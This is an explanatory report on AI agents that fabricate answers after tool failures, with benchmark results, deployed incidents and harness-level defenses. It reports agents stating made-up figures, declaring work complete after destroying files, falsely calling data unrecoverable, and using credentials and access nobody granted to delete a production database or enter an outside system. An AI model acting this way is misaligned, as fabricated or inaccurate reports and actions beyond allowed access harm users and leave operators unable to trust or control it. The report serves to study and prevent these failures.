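*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, by Gün Kaynar, Boshen Yan and Carl Kingsford of Carnegie Mellon University, measures how often each outcome occurs. The researchers used fault injection, deliberately causing a known error and recording what the agent did next. They gave agents real files with working permissions, real databases, a local web server and a command line restricted to 24 commands, whereas many such tests imitate tools with canned error messages.

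The 30 tasks each needed between two and seven tool calls. Every task had a known right answer and a second way to reach it. A run went like this:

1. A program set up a fresh folder with the task's files and databases.
2. The agent's first call to a chosen tool failed in one of nine ways, such as a timeout, a 401 or a result with some of the data missing.
3. If the agent repeated the call, the outcome depended on the fault. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases cleared half the time. The other six faults never cleared.
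4. The agent had 20 steps to finish.
5. Claude Opus 5.5 compared the final answer with the right one and labelled it correct, fabricated or an honest failure. Runs that produced no answer counted as honest failures.

Four models made 525 such runs each, 2,100 in total.

| Model | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% |
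| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% |
| All four | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |

In one case of fabrication, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the correct figure was $48,750.

Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often. When Haiku failed, it fabricated about half the time, compared with about a third for Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest model in the test. A model that fails less often can therefore have failures that are harder to spot. None of the four models tested is among the strongest available today.

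The grading counts any wrong answer as a fabrication, whatever caused it. In 118 of the 2,100 runs, the agent never made the call that was supposed to fail, so a fault could not have caused a wrong answer in those runs. Some of the 17.3% are probably mistakes the agents would have made even with working tools.

### Partial data and plain refusals

The results differ a great deal between types of fault.

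| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Corrupted output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| File permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Network error | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
| Login required (401) | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Program exits with an error | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| Not found | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
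| Database locked | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

The 401 error in this test never cleared, as with an expired token that the agent cannot renew. The agent found the answer elsewhere in a third of these runs and admitted that it couldn't find it in just over half. In 13.2%, it stated a wrong answer as fact even though the error was visible. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026), a benchmark in which every run starts with a visible tool failure, also finds that models claim outcomes they never observed.

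Partial data led to fabrication almost three times as often as the 401 error did, and the true gap may be wider. The partial-data fault occurred in 307 runs but changed nothing in 84 of them, for instance because the result had only one row. If all of the roughly 124 fabrications came from the other 223 runs, the fabrication rate among runs with damaged data was 56%.

Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model. They calculate that fault type explains 6.1% of the variation in fabrication and the choice of model explains 3.8%. Most of the variation therefore has some other source, perhaps the tasks themselves. The conclusion also depends heavily on one fault, partial data. Fabrication rates for the other eight faults range from 6% to 16%, a narrower range than the one between models.

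### Bad data accepted on first contact

Kaynar and colleagues argue that fabrication comes from what they call silent ingestion, in which the agent accepts damaged data as valid the first time it sees it and bases its answer on that data. They favor this explanation over the idea that agents make something up under pressure, when a call keeps failing and the steps run out.

The first evidence comes from retries. Among faults that never clear, agents that repeated a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated an answer in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that repeated it at most once. This comparison is weaker than it looks because a call that returns partial data never visibly fails, so runs with partial data mostly land in the low-retry group whatever the agent does. The researchers therefore also counted how often agents repeated a call that had returned partial or corrupted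 data. In 554 of 609 runs, the agent repeated it at most once, and 27.8% of those 554 runs ended in a fabricated answer. After a 401 error or a denied permission, the fabrication rate stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried.

The better evidence is an experiment in which the same call failed at the same point and only the returned content changed. The same four models each ran 27 of the tasks three times, for a total of 324 runs for each kind of content.

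| What the tool returned | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| A message that the data was unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

Overall, agents fabricated less than half as often when a tool returned a denial instead of partial data. The rate fell from 25% to zero for DeepSeek-V4, but only from 37% to 33% for Llama-3.1-8B, so the weakest model fabricated about as readily after a denial as it did with partial data. Empty results produced a fabrication rate between the two, which is consistent with the factory agent that read zero rows as a perfect quality record.

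Honest failures barely changed across the three conditions. Fewer runs ended in fabrication and more ended in correct answers, presumably because the denial prompted agents to look for the second route. This seems at odds with the 78.1% honest failures after a denied file permission. The results probably differ because no tool could open a locked file, and the main test stopped agents from unlocking it themselves.

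The experiment shows that the content causes the fabrication. It doesn't show whether the agents overlooked the gap or saw it and carried on.

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, help to explain which damaged results are dangerous. They asked models for single facts from invented company systems, such as an account balance, forced them to call a tool, and made sure that the tool never returned a usable value. Their count of dishonest answers covers made-up values and false excuses, such as a claim that the model isn't allowed to see balances. On 688 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave these rates:

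| What the tool returned | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|
| A server error or timeout | 0.0% |
| A result cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| An empty result | 8.1% |
| A result without the needed field | 14.0% |
| An outdated value | 18.6% |
| Unreadable characters in place of the value | 23.3% |
| The word "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | 45.3% |

Truncated results did little harm in this test, whereas Kaynar and colleagues found partial data to be the worst fault. The two findings are compatible. When a reply is cut off before the balance, the balance is obviously missing, but an agent can still add up half a sales table and get a total. Faults seem to be dangerous when they return something that can pass for an answer, as even a placeholder often could in this test.

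### Written reasoning and instructions to be honest

Most of these agents write out their reasoning before each call, which gives them a chance to note that a result looks incomplete. Kaynar and colleagues reran the whole test without this reasoning. The share of correct answers stayed at 45.5%, but fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% overall and from 38% to 52% when the data was partial. Written reasoning evidently leads agents to admit failure in some cases where they would otherwise fabricate an answer.

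Kraishan seems to find the opposite. He compared three reasoning models, which are trained to deliberate before they answer, with ordinary models from the same families. The reasoning models treated a faulty result as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Both groups recovered at about the same rate.

However, Kaynar and colleagues compared the same model with and without reasoning, while Kraishan compared separately trained models. He also judged noticing by what an agent wrote after the tool result, so a model that spotted a problem in its hidden reasoning and changed course without mentioning it would count as not having noticed. That would produce the pattern he found, but this explanation is a guess, and three pairs of models are too few to settle it.

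Telling agents to be honest helps only in some cases. Kaynar and colleagues added a short clause telling agents to report unavailable data and never invent a value. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, with almost no loss of correct answers. It fell from 15% to 6% after a denied permission and from 13% to 7% after a 401 error, but with partial data it went from 38% to 40%. An agent that treats partial data as complete has no reason to apply the instruction.

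Telling agents to check tool results more carefully did not help in Kraishan's test. He instructed two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check briefly after every call whether the result was as expected. They detected plausible wrong values in 59.6% of runs with this instruction and 60.6% without it.

Sethi and colleagues got much better results with a more specific requirement. The model had to write a line before its answer stating whether the retrieval had succeeded or failed, and the prompt listed what counts as failure, such as an error, an empty result, a redacted placeholder or unreadable text. Dishonest answers fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. However, every tool result in the benchmark was unusable, so a model that always declared failure would have scored perfectly. The experiment therefore can't show how often the requirement would make an agent reject good data. The listed failures were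 also recognisable on sight, unlike a table with half its rows missing.

Developers seem to give agents little guidance on what to do when a tool fails. Sethi and colleagues read the standard prompts of nine widely used agent frameworks and found no such guidance in any of them.

### Visible and silent faults in other tests

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) separates whether an agent can see a fault from whether trying again would fix it. Its benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks built from 270 simulated tools. Each task runs once with working tools and once with each of four faults. A fault is either an explicit error or a wrong value in the correct format, such as a negative stock count, and it either disappears after the first call or stays.

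All nine models also attempted the tasks with faulty tools under a longer prompt that warned of tool failures and described ways to recover. The table shows the task completion rates for two of them. With working tools, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77.00% of tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 71.25%.

| Model and prompt | Error, temporary | Error, permanent | Wrong value, temporary | Wrong value, permanent |
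|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.00% | 27.00% | 5.75% | 6.00% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, warned | 75.50% | 39.50% | 27.75% | 25.25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.75% | 30.00% | 6.75% | 9.00% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, warned | 65.25% | 42.50% | 43.25% | 34.00% |

Without the warning, a single wrong value made nearly every task fail, even when repeating the call once would have corrected it. The warning helped these two models a great deal, unlike the one-line instructions above. It was longer and more concrete, and a negative stock count is easier to doubt than a plausible number. The warning did little for MiniMax-M2.7, which completed about 9% of the tasks with a temporary wrong value whether or not it received the warning.

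Zhu and colleagues measured recovery separately from task success across nine models. With a warning in place, recovery was on average 37 points lower for wrong values than for explicit errors.

Agents can notice a fault and still fail to recover from it, especially when the error is permanent. Warned agents recovered from 81% of temporary errors but only 38% of permanent ones, which require either another tool or a decision to stop. Of the four faults in Kraishan's runs, only a missing tool clearly reduced the share of runs that ended in the expected state, even though agents noticed it more than 90% of the time.

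Larger models were not much better at recovering. Among the six open models in ToolMaze, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of about 18 points in ordinary task success and about 5 points in recovery. These estimates are rough because there were only six models, and they came from different companies and differed in much besides size.

In *Beyond Function Calling*, Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026) examined whether agents fail because they can't recover or because they don't know what has gone wrong. Their 1,106 tasks contain five kinds of problem: outdated documentation, arguments lost on the way to the tool, unstable tools, results in an unexpected format, and sources that disagree. Every task could still be solved, but the best of twelve models, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, solved only 51.3%, compared with 45.3% for GPT-5.4 and 41.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

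The models did best with unexpected formats, where the right value is still present (58% on average). They did worst when something between the agent and the tool had dropped or renamed an argument (26%). The agent's own call looks correct then, so the fault is hard to find.

On a sample of 200 tasks, Tian and colleagues gave five models that had failed either ten extra rounds with no added information or a short hint about the problem. The extra rounds raised accuracy by 3.5 to 11.5 points. The hint raised it by 25.5 to 35.5 points, which recovered most of the accuracy lost to the faults. GPT-5.4-Mini reached 84.0% with hints and 52.0% with extra rounds. The main obstacle therefore seems to be diagnosing the failure. Agents in real use get no such hint and often don't learn that they have failed.

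*ReliabilityBench* (Aayush Gupta, 2025) reports more encouraging results. It tested two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, in 1,280 runs across scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Agents with the basic ReAct design recovered from 38 of 47 faults (81%). Agents with Reflexion, which adds written reflection after a failure, recovered from 35 of 52 (67%). With so few faults, chance could explain the difference. Rate limits, where a service refuses calls that come too quickly, did more damage than any other single fault, but the effect was only 2.5 points. The study's headline figure, a drop in success from 96.9% to 88.1%, came from rewording the tasks, not from breaking the tools.

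The recovery rate was probably high because the tasks were short and many of the faults were visible. It is close to the 81% in ToolMaze for temporary errors. The tests broadly agree that agents handle visible, temporary errors fairly well, and do much worse when an error is permanent or isn't marked as an error.

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tests the reverse problem, whether models trust a working tool. In 750 of its 1,000 tasks, the tool returns a value that conflicts with what the model has probably memorised, and the model should use the tool's value. The other 250 tasks need no tool. The best of the 19 models, Grok-4.3, called the tool and used its result properly in 86.3% of the 750 tasks. It didn't call the tool in 11.8%, ignored the returned value in 1.7% and added invented details in 0.1%. Apart from two Llama models, no model ignored the result in more than about 5.5% of tasks.

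The models nearly always accepted what they received, even when it contradicted their own memory. This is correct when the tool works, but it lets wrong values through when the tool is broken.

### Results on newer models

None of the tests above includes today's strongest models, but two studies from November 2026 tested models that come closer. Dip and colleagues had agents count the catalogue records that met two or three conditions, in runs with silent miscounts like the one described earlier. Seven open models reported a wrong count in 74.0% of these runs. The newer GPT-5.6 models did no better as a group. Luna reported a wrong count in 59.0% of runs, Terra in 62.3% and Sol in 89.4%.

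These agents saw no evidence of the fault, because the catalogue returned only a number and repeating the query gave the same number. An agent could have exposed the fault by also counting the records that fail one condition and checking whether the parts added up to the whole. When Dip and colleagues told the GPT-5.6 models to run this check themselves, wrong answers fell to 4.5%. But correct answers in runs without a fault also fell, from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because the models refused to answer most questions.

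Even when the harness warned the open models that a count had failed a consistency check, they still reported that count in 64.4% of cases. They had noticed the problem, since their stated confidence dropped sharply and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. Allowing them to answer "cannot be determined" reduced wrong answers after a warning from 70.1% to 18.2%, which suggests that many had treated a number as required. Among the newer models, a warning alone cut GPT-5.6 Sol's wrong answers to 11.3%, but Luna's stayed above 60%.

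Strong models now seem to have much less trouble with visible faults. *AgentFaultBench* (Sachin Gupta, 2026) tested agents on creating an issue and writing a report in GitLab, a real system for managing software projects, while requests failed or replies went missing. In the later experiments, GPT-6.1 Sol and a Claude model completed every recoverable case that the study could score, without any advice. GPT-4o mini, a much older model, left the system in the right state in 72 of 96 runs. The tasks were easier because the prompt supplied the exact text of the issue and the report, and the harness handled part of the recovery automatically.

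Stronger models have thus nearly closed one half of the gap Kraishan measured, at least on simple tasks, but the results for GPT-5.6 give little reason to think they have closed the other half.

### Failures that begin before the agent

A better model can't fix a fault in the tool. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, looked for where silent failures originate in ToolUniverse, a platform that connects agents to scientific databases. A small program called a wrapper turns the agent's tool call into a request to the database's programming interface (API). Information can go missing in the wrapper or in the API.

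The researchers had one agent compare documentation, websites and program code to find likely faults, and another run questions to test for them. They then checked 198 test cases from 15 databases by hand and confirmed 91 silent failures. Of these, 52 began in the API and 25 in the wrapper, which together made up 85%. Most of the rest came from the database or from the agent's reading of a result.

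Some examples:

- **API:** A database of antimicrobial peptides shows each peptide's predicted activity on its website, but the API leaves the figure out.
- **Wrapper:** ClinVar, a database of genetic variants, marks which submissions count towards its overall verdict on a variant. The API returns this mark and the wrapper drops it.
- **Agent:** A genomics tool returned a score on a logarithmic scale that its documentation defines, and the agent described it as a general measure of confidence.

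The agent usually told the user about an obvious failure, such as a refused login, but often didn't mention when the wrapper might have cut a result short.

Singh and colleagues warn that the 85% is not an estimate for tools in general. They searched for conflicts between websites, APIs and wrappers, so that is mostly what they found. They also counted a feature that exists on the website but not in the API as a failure, which is a broader definition than a wrong answer to a request. Their agent ran on a small Gemini model, and each test concentrated on a single database, so the agent had few chances to add errors of its own.

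Still, some public services do produce the kind of fault that misled agents most in the Carnegie Mellon test. Dip and colleagues asked 14 research services for more records per page than they allow. Six returned a shorter list with a success code and no error message. An agent that adds up such a list will make the same mistake as the agent that reported $32,000 in revenue.

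## What harm have such failures done in deployed agents?

Some deployed agents have destroyed real files and databases, whereas in most of the experiments so far, an agent that overlooked a fault gave a wrong answer about test data. Three cases from 2025 and 2026 are documented well enough to follow step by step: Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent at a company named PocketOS, and OpenAI's Codex. All three agents could run commands directly on a computer or a cloud service, where one wrong call can delete a lot of data.

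### Gemini CLI, July 2025

Gemini CLI is an agent that works through a computer's command line. Anuraag Gupta, a product manager who was trying it out on Windows, asked it to rename the folder it was working in and move the files into a new one. Vanlightly's *Remediation*, which draws on the transcript, and WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) together give these steps:

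1. The agent noted that it couldn't rename a folder while working inside it. It proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there.
2. It ran the command to create the folder. The command failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked.
3. It moved the first file. When the destination folder doesn't exist, the Windows move command renames the file instead, so the file took the missing folder's name.
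4. It moved the second file, which took the same name and overwrote the first. Each later move destroyed another file.
5. It listed the old folder, found it empty and declared this stage of the work complete.
6. The user couldn't find the new folder and asked the agent to undo the move. The agent looked for the files in a folder that had never existed, and eventually admitted that it had lost them.

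The source error was the first move, which the agent made without a destination folder. Trying to create the folder was a correct step that produced no result, like the lookup with the expired token in Maria's refund. The later moves were inherited errors.

A check after the first move would have saved every file, because that move only renamed one. In a folder of 40 files, each of the next 39 moves would have destroyed one file. WinBuzzer calls the missing check "read-after-write", meaning reading the state back after changing it.

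In step 5, the agent checked the old folder, but that folder would have been empty whether the move had succeeded or failed in this way. The last file had presumably survived outside it, under the missing folder's name. Listing the new folder at any point would have exposed the problem.

A user of Cursor, another coding tool, lost files to a similar mistake. *Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)*, the user's post on Cursor's forum, describes a script that gave different files the same name, so that they overwrote one another. Checking for duplicate names before running the script would have prevented the loss, but the agent didn't do this, nor did it count the files afterwards.

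### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations and payments. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live production database, which customers depend on. The agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's top model. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane.

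| Step | What happened | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | During a routine task in a test environment, the agent met a credential mismatch | Visible failure |
| 2 | It chose to delete a storage volume to fix the mismatch, assuming that this would affect only the test environment | New error (the source) |
| 3 | It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it | New error |
| 4 | It sent the deletion request, and the hosting company, Railway, deleted the production volume | Inherited error |
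| 5 | The volume's backups disappeared too | Consequence |
| 6 | PocketOS restored a copy that was three months old | Consequence |

Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, a Saturday, the rental companies had no record of the customers arriving to collect cars they had reserved. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

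The cascade could have ended at step 2 if the agent had reported the mismatch and stopped. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. The volume's identifier was real, but the agent was wrong about what it referred to. Looking up the volume's environment before deleting it would probably have exposed the mistake.

PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to the whole account. The credential mismatch had stopped the agent in the test environment. The second credential let it continue and also gave it access to the live system.

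Railway confirms the deletion request and the source of the token. The evidence for the assumption in step 2 is weaker because it comes from the agent's own account. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had "guessed" the deletion would affect only the test environment, but a model can write a convincing explanation without reporting what caused its behaviour.

### Railway's side of the story

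Railway gives its account in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The request carried a valid token, so the service treated it like any other program's request. Beyond that, the two companies disagree on several points. Both had reasons to present the facts favourably, since Crane had contacted lawyers and Railway was defending its product.

Crane writes that every Railway token gives full access. Abdelwahab replies that customers could limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the token creation process didn't make this option obvious. A token limited to the test environment would have prevented this deletion. But these limits control where a token works, so a token for managing production web addresses might still have been able to delete production data.

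**Delayed deletion.** Railway kept volumes deleted through its website for 48 hours in case the customer changed their mind, but a deletion request sent by a program took effect at once. Another customer had already lost a volume this way on 13 April. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee tells that customer that such deletions are immediate and permanent. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to requests from programs.

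Crane believed the backups had been deleted along with the volume. Abdelwahab says Railway also keeps copies at another site, and that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable. Railway eventually recovered the database, as Tom's Hardware also reports.

Crane accepts part of the blame in PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026): "Our mistake was having a production key on our computer."

### Codex, July 2026

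OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models in July 2026, and within days some users reported that the largest, Sol, had deleted their data. Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* says that investor Matt Shumer lost almost all the files on his Mac and software engineer Bruno Lemos lost a production database.

Thibault Sottiaux, who leads work on OpenAI's coding agent Codex, gave an explanation that Willison (2026) quotes. It involves `HOME`, a setting that tells programs where to find the user's personal folder, which usually holds their documents, photos and projects. The chain went roughly like this:

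1. The model wanted a temporary folder for its work.
2. It tried to redefine `HOME` so that the name would refer to the temporary folder.
3. It then deleted the real home folder by mistake.

Redefining `HOME` was the source error, because it gave a disposable folder the name of an important one. The deletion was an inherited error if the agent still took `HOME` to mean the temporary folder, and a new error if it simply named the wrong target. Sottiaux's short statement is consistent with both.

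This can happen when a harness runs each command separately, so a setting changed in one command reverts in the next. Suppose the first command sets `HOME` to `/tmp/test`, and a later one deletes the folder `HOME` refers to. If the setting has reverted to `/Users/maria`, the second command deletes Maria's files. As with Gemini CLI, the agent would be relying on a change that was not in place. Printing the full path before the deletion would expose the error.

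Sottiaux says the deletions most commonly occurred when Codex had full access to the computer, with no sandbox to limit which files it could change, and auto review, a feature that checks risky actions, was off. OpenAI's documentation says that in the standard automatic mode, Codex asks for approval before it edits files outside its working folder. In that mode, the user would probably have had a chance to stop the deletion.

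Some users may have enabled full access unintentionally. Renascence, summarising a report by The Decoder, says OpenAI later removed one way the mode could turn on by accident. OpenAI also changed Codex to verify the target before deleting anything. According to Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files*, Sottiaux considered the behaviour undesirable even when a user had deliberately switched off the protections.

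This explanation fits Shumer's loss better than some of the other cases, since it doesn't obviously account for a deleted production database. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes another case, reported by the developer Joey Kudish. Sol finished the task correctly, then began a cleanup that Kudish hadn't requested. A subagent (a second agent working for the first) received a wrong or incomplete path and started deleting files from the home folder. Kudish recovered them from backups.

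Similar mistakes have occurred with other companies' agents. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis of a log from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, after it had deleted most of the contents of a user's Mac. The deletion command listed three project folders and then `~/`, shorthand for the home folder.

### Concerns for operators

An operator who relies on an agent's own reports can overlook a loss or give up on data that could be recovered. Gemini CLI announced that the move was complete after it had destroyed the files. Vanlightly recounts that in July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, who had told it to change nothing. The agent then told him that the data was gone for good and that a rollback to an earlier version was impossible. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and got his data back.

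Half-finished changes can outlast the original failure. After PocketOS restored its old backup, customers who had joined in the previous three months were missing from its database. Stripe, the payment company, still had their records and continued to bill them. Crane expected reconciling the two sets of records to take weeks. Manual repairs can add new errors. If a rental company re-enters a lost booking and the original later comes back with the recovered database, the booking may appear twice.

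A third concern is that agents may look for other credentials when they are blocked. At PocketOS, the agent responded to a credential problem by finding a more powerful credential. System cards, which are developers' safety reports on their models, also describe agents finding and using credentials that nobody had given them, according to Forkast's summary of OpenAI's card and *Claude Code*'s summary of Anthropic's. Refusing a login therefore gives limited protection if the agent can access another key.

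SecurityWeek reports on a case that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026. During a security exercise, Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally disabled its target machine by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. This made the exercise impossible, and the model tried to abandon it, but a flaw in the test setup prevented it from doing so.

The model then reached the open internet and entered an outside organisation's system, which it took to be part of the exercise. It used a password stored there to gain administrator access, changed account settings and read one person's private information. The session ended only when the model had used up its computing allowance. This happened in a test, not a deployed product, but the organisation was real. The cascade began with the conflicting address. The model tried to report failure at that point, which would have ended the cascade,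 but the software around it had no working way to accept the report.

### Cascading failures in OWASP's list

OWASP is a non-profit whose lists of security risks are a common reference for software developers. In December 2025 it published a list of ten risks for AI agents, and "Cascading Failures" is the eighth. OWASP (2025) says it developed the list with more than 100 experts.

Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, defines a cascading failure as a single fault or malicious event that spreads across linked agents, whose automatic actions make it more harmful. Sotiropoulos gives the example of a security agent that mistakes ordinary network traffic for an attack. Other agents accept the alert and shut down services or cut off parts of the network, causing an outage even though nobody has attacked the company.

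An early draft of the entry, Henderson and Nagpal's *Cascading Failures in Agentic AI*, has an example closer to Maria's refund. A planning agent makes up the finance department's approval of mass refunds, and a second agent pays out thousands of them. The draft also warns that correcting the original data may not end a cascade, because agents may already have saved plans based on the wrong data.

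OWASP's definition covers faults that spread between agents, so in that respect it is narrower than the one used here. In the Gemini CLI and PocketOS cases, a single agent carried its own error from one call to the next. Kudish's case fits OWASP's definition better, since one agent passed a bad path to another. The PocketOS incident also fits another entry on the list, "Identity & Privilege Abuse", which covers agents that inherit more authority than they should have.

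The draft's five longer scenarios all begin with an attacker, whereas the deletions described here began with ordinary mistakes. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), which announced the final list, says the list draws on real events. It names an example for six of the ten risks, but not for cascading failures.

### What incident reports can show

The cases above show that a failed command or a credential problem can end in the loss of someone's data, but not how often this happens. To estimate the risk, one would also need to know how many times agents did similar work without causing damage. OpenAI said it had investigated "a handful of reports" and described such deletions as rare, but the public reports don't include that number.

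The number of entries in incident databases is not a reliable measure of how often these failures happen. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) treats losses by several developers as one incident, and its description is AI-generated and relies on press coverage. AI Incident Database's entry on Gemini CLI, *Incident 1178* (2025), lists a single news article, which relies on the user's own account. That database also groups similar cases under the first one reported, so a growing problem could add few new entries.

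Early reports can also become outdated. Heise's *AI agent deletes data* describes a company working from a three-month-old backup with significant gaps in its data. The article appeared before Railway recovered the PocketOS database, so someone who read only that article would think the loss was permanent.

Incident databases may miss less dramatic failures. People notice when their files disappear, and some post about it. But a refund to the wrong customer looks like an ordinary payment, and the shop may learn of it only if a customer complains.

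## How can a bad call be caught before its result is used?

A shop may never notice that it refunded the wrong customer, so it is best to stop such a refund before the money moves. Software can check a tool call while the model writes it, when the harness receives it, during a rehearsal with simulated tools, and as results come back.

| Check | Errors it can catch | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
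| Limits on what the model can write | Invented tool names, made-up identifiers | A real value that is the wrong one |
| Tracing where each argument came from | Made-up identifiers | A real identifier for the wrong record |
| A trial run with simulated tools | Skipped steps, unfinished tasks | Anything that depends on the real database or login |
| A monitor that reads the run | Repeated failures, answers that no tool output supports | Incomplete data that looks complete |

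### Limits on what the model can write

Every tool has a schema, a formal description of its arguments that gives their names, their types and sometimes a list of allowed values. Many harnesses compare a finished call with the schema and return an error if the two don't match. A stricter technique, constrained decoding, prevents the model from writing an invalid call in the first place. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) describes how it works:

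1. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.
2. A separate program tests each token to see whether the text would still satisfy the constraint with that token added.
3. The program sets the probability of every token that fails to zero.
4. The software picks the next token from those that remain, and the cycle starts again.

If the factory agent that made up the station "BOND-1" could write only S1 to S6, it couldn't invent a station, but it could still choose the wrong one and get real data about it. For example, if each identifier were one token and the model gave BOND-1 a probability of 90%, S4 (the right station) 6% and S3 4%, removing BOND-1 would raise S4 to 60% and S3 to 40%. This problem didn't arise in the Siemens experiment, where Chethan found that the model chose correctly every time it had a list.

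Restricting a model to a list of allowed values can also lead it to call a tool when it should call none. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) restricted small models to real tool names. On one benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B chose the right tool 78.1% of the time, up from 49.5%, because its format errors disappeared. On another, Qwen2.5-3B's reliability score fell from 83.6% to 60.9%, probably because the restriction made it more likely to pick a tool even when none was suitable. The allowed values included special entries such as "None", so including an option to call no tool may not be enough. The experiment didn't test stronger models, which may choose better.

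A fixed list is practical for six stations but not for a shop's orders, which change all day. The harness can instead build the list from live data. *Play by the Type Rules* (2025) does something similar for database queries, restricting what a model writes so that it matches the database's contents.

In Maria's case, the harness could look up her orders and allow only those numbers. The model might still choose the wrong one of her three orders, but it couldn't write Jonas Weber's. The expired token would then have been fairly harmless, because the lookup would have failed and the empty list would have left the model with no order number to write. But if the developer sets the harness to drop the restriction whenever it can't fetch a list, the model could write 48213 again.

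The harness can replace long identifiers with short aliases. It gives each record a label such as `order-1` or `order-2`, shows the model only the label, and restores the real identifier before running the call. Hale's small test, in which integers replaced UUIDs, suggests that aliases prevent most copying errors in large tasks. Aliases should also make it harder to swap near-identical codes, such as those of the two accounts in the tianpan.co example.

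Aliases make slips rarer, but the slips that remain are more likely to go unnoticed, which Hale's error counts don't show. A slip in a UUID usually ends in an error or an empty result, but a slip from `order-2` to `order-3` returns a real order whenever the table has a third one. Aliases also lose their meaning when the run ends. If the agent saves a note about `order-2` and reads it the next day, the label may refer to somebody else's order.

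Some of the most useful limits are simple design choices. In *Writing effective tools for agents*, Anthropic recommends namespacing, or naming tools so that the boundaries between them are clear. Names such as `shop_find_orders` and `warehouse_find_orders` would prevent name clashes when a harness merges tools from several servers. Anthropic also advises developers to have their tools return meaningful context. If the shop's eligibility check had returned the customer's name with the amount, "Jonas Weber" would have appeared two calls before the payment.

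### Tracing where an argument came from

A harness can also check where a value came from. This record is called argument provenance, and most work on it aims to stop prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or email that an agent reads. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to their boss. The agent may take the text of the email from the page, but not the recipient's address.

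The PACT monitor checks each argument separately. It assigns every argument a role, such as "target" for a recipient or "content" for a message, and every value one of four trust levels. From most to least trusted, these are: trusted constants, the user's words, tool outputs and external content. By default, a target must come from the user or a trusted constant, while content can come from any source.

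Before a call runs, PACT looks up the origin of each value:

1. If the value exactly matches something the user wrote or a trusted constant, it gets that source's label.
2. Otherwise, if it exactly matches a field or identifier in an earlier tool output, it gets that field's label.
3. Otherwise, if it is clearly a transformed version of known values, PACT combines their labels and keeps the lowest trust level.
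4. Otherwise, if the origin is unclear and the argument controls something important, such as a recipient or a command, the value gets a low trust level.
5. In the remaining cases, a language model guesses the origin, and PACT uses a cautious label if the model isn't confident.

PACT blocks a tool call if any argument's trust level is below the minimum for that argument's role. It can also bar particular sources from supplying particular arguments.

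PACT has no label for a made-up value, but the same procedure can check order 48213 in call 2. Maria's message contains no order number and the only tool output so far is the 401 error, so steps 1 and 2 find nothing. The number isn't a transformed version of anything either. PACT's default rules class an argument called "id" as a "selector", an ambiguous role, so the number might go to the language model in step 5. If the shop instead classes it as a target, because it determines who gets the money, step 4 gives it a low trust level and PACT blocks the call.

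The default minimum would also block the correct refund. Maria never gave her order number, so it has to come from the order search, and tool outputs rank below the user. The shop would need to lower the minimum to allow tool outputs.

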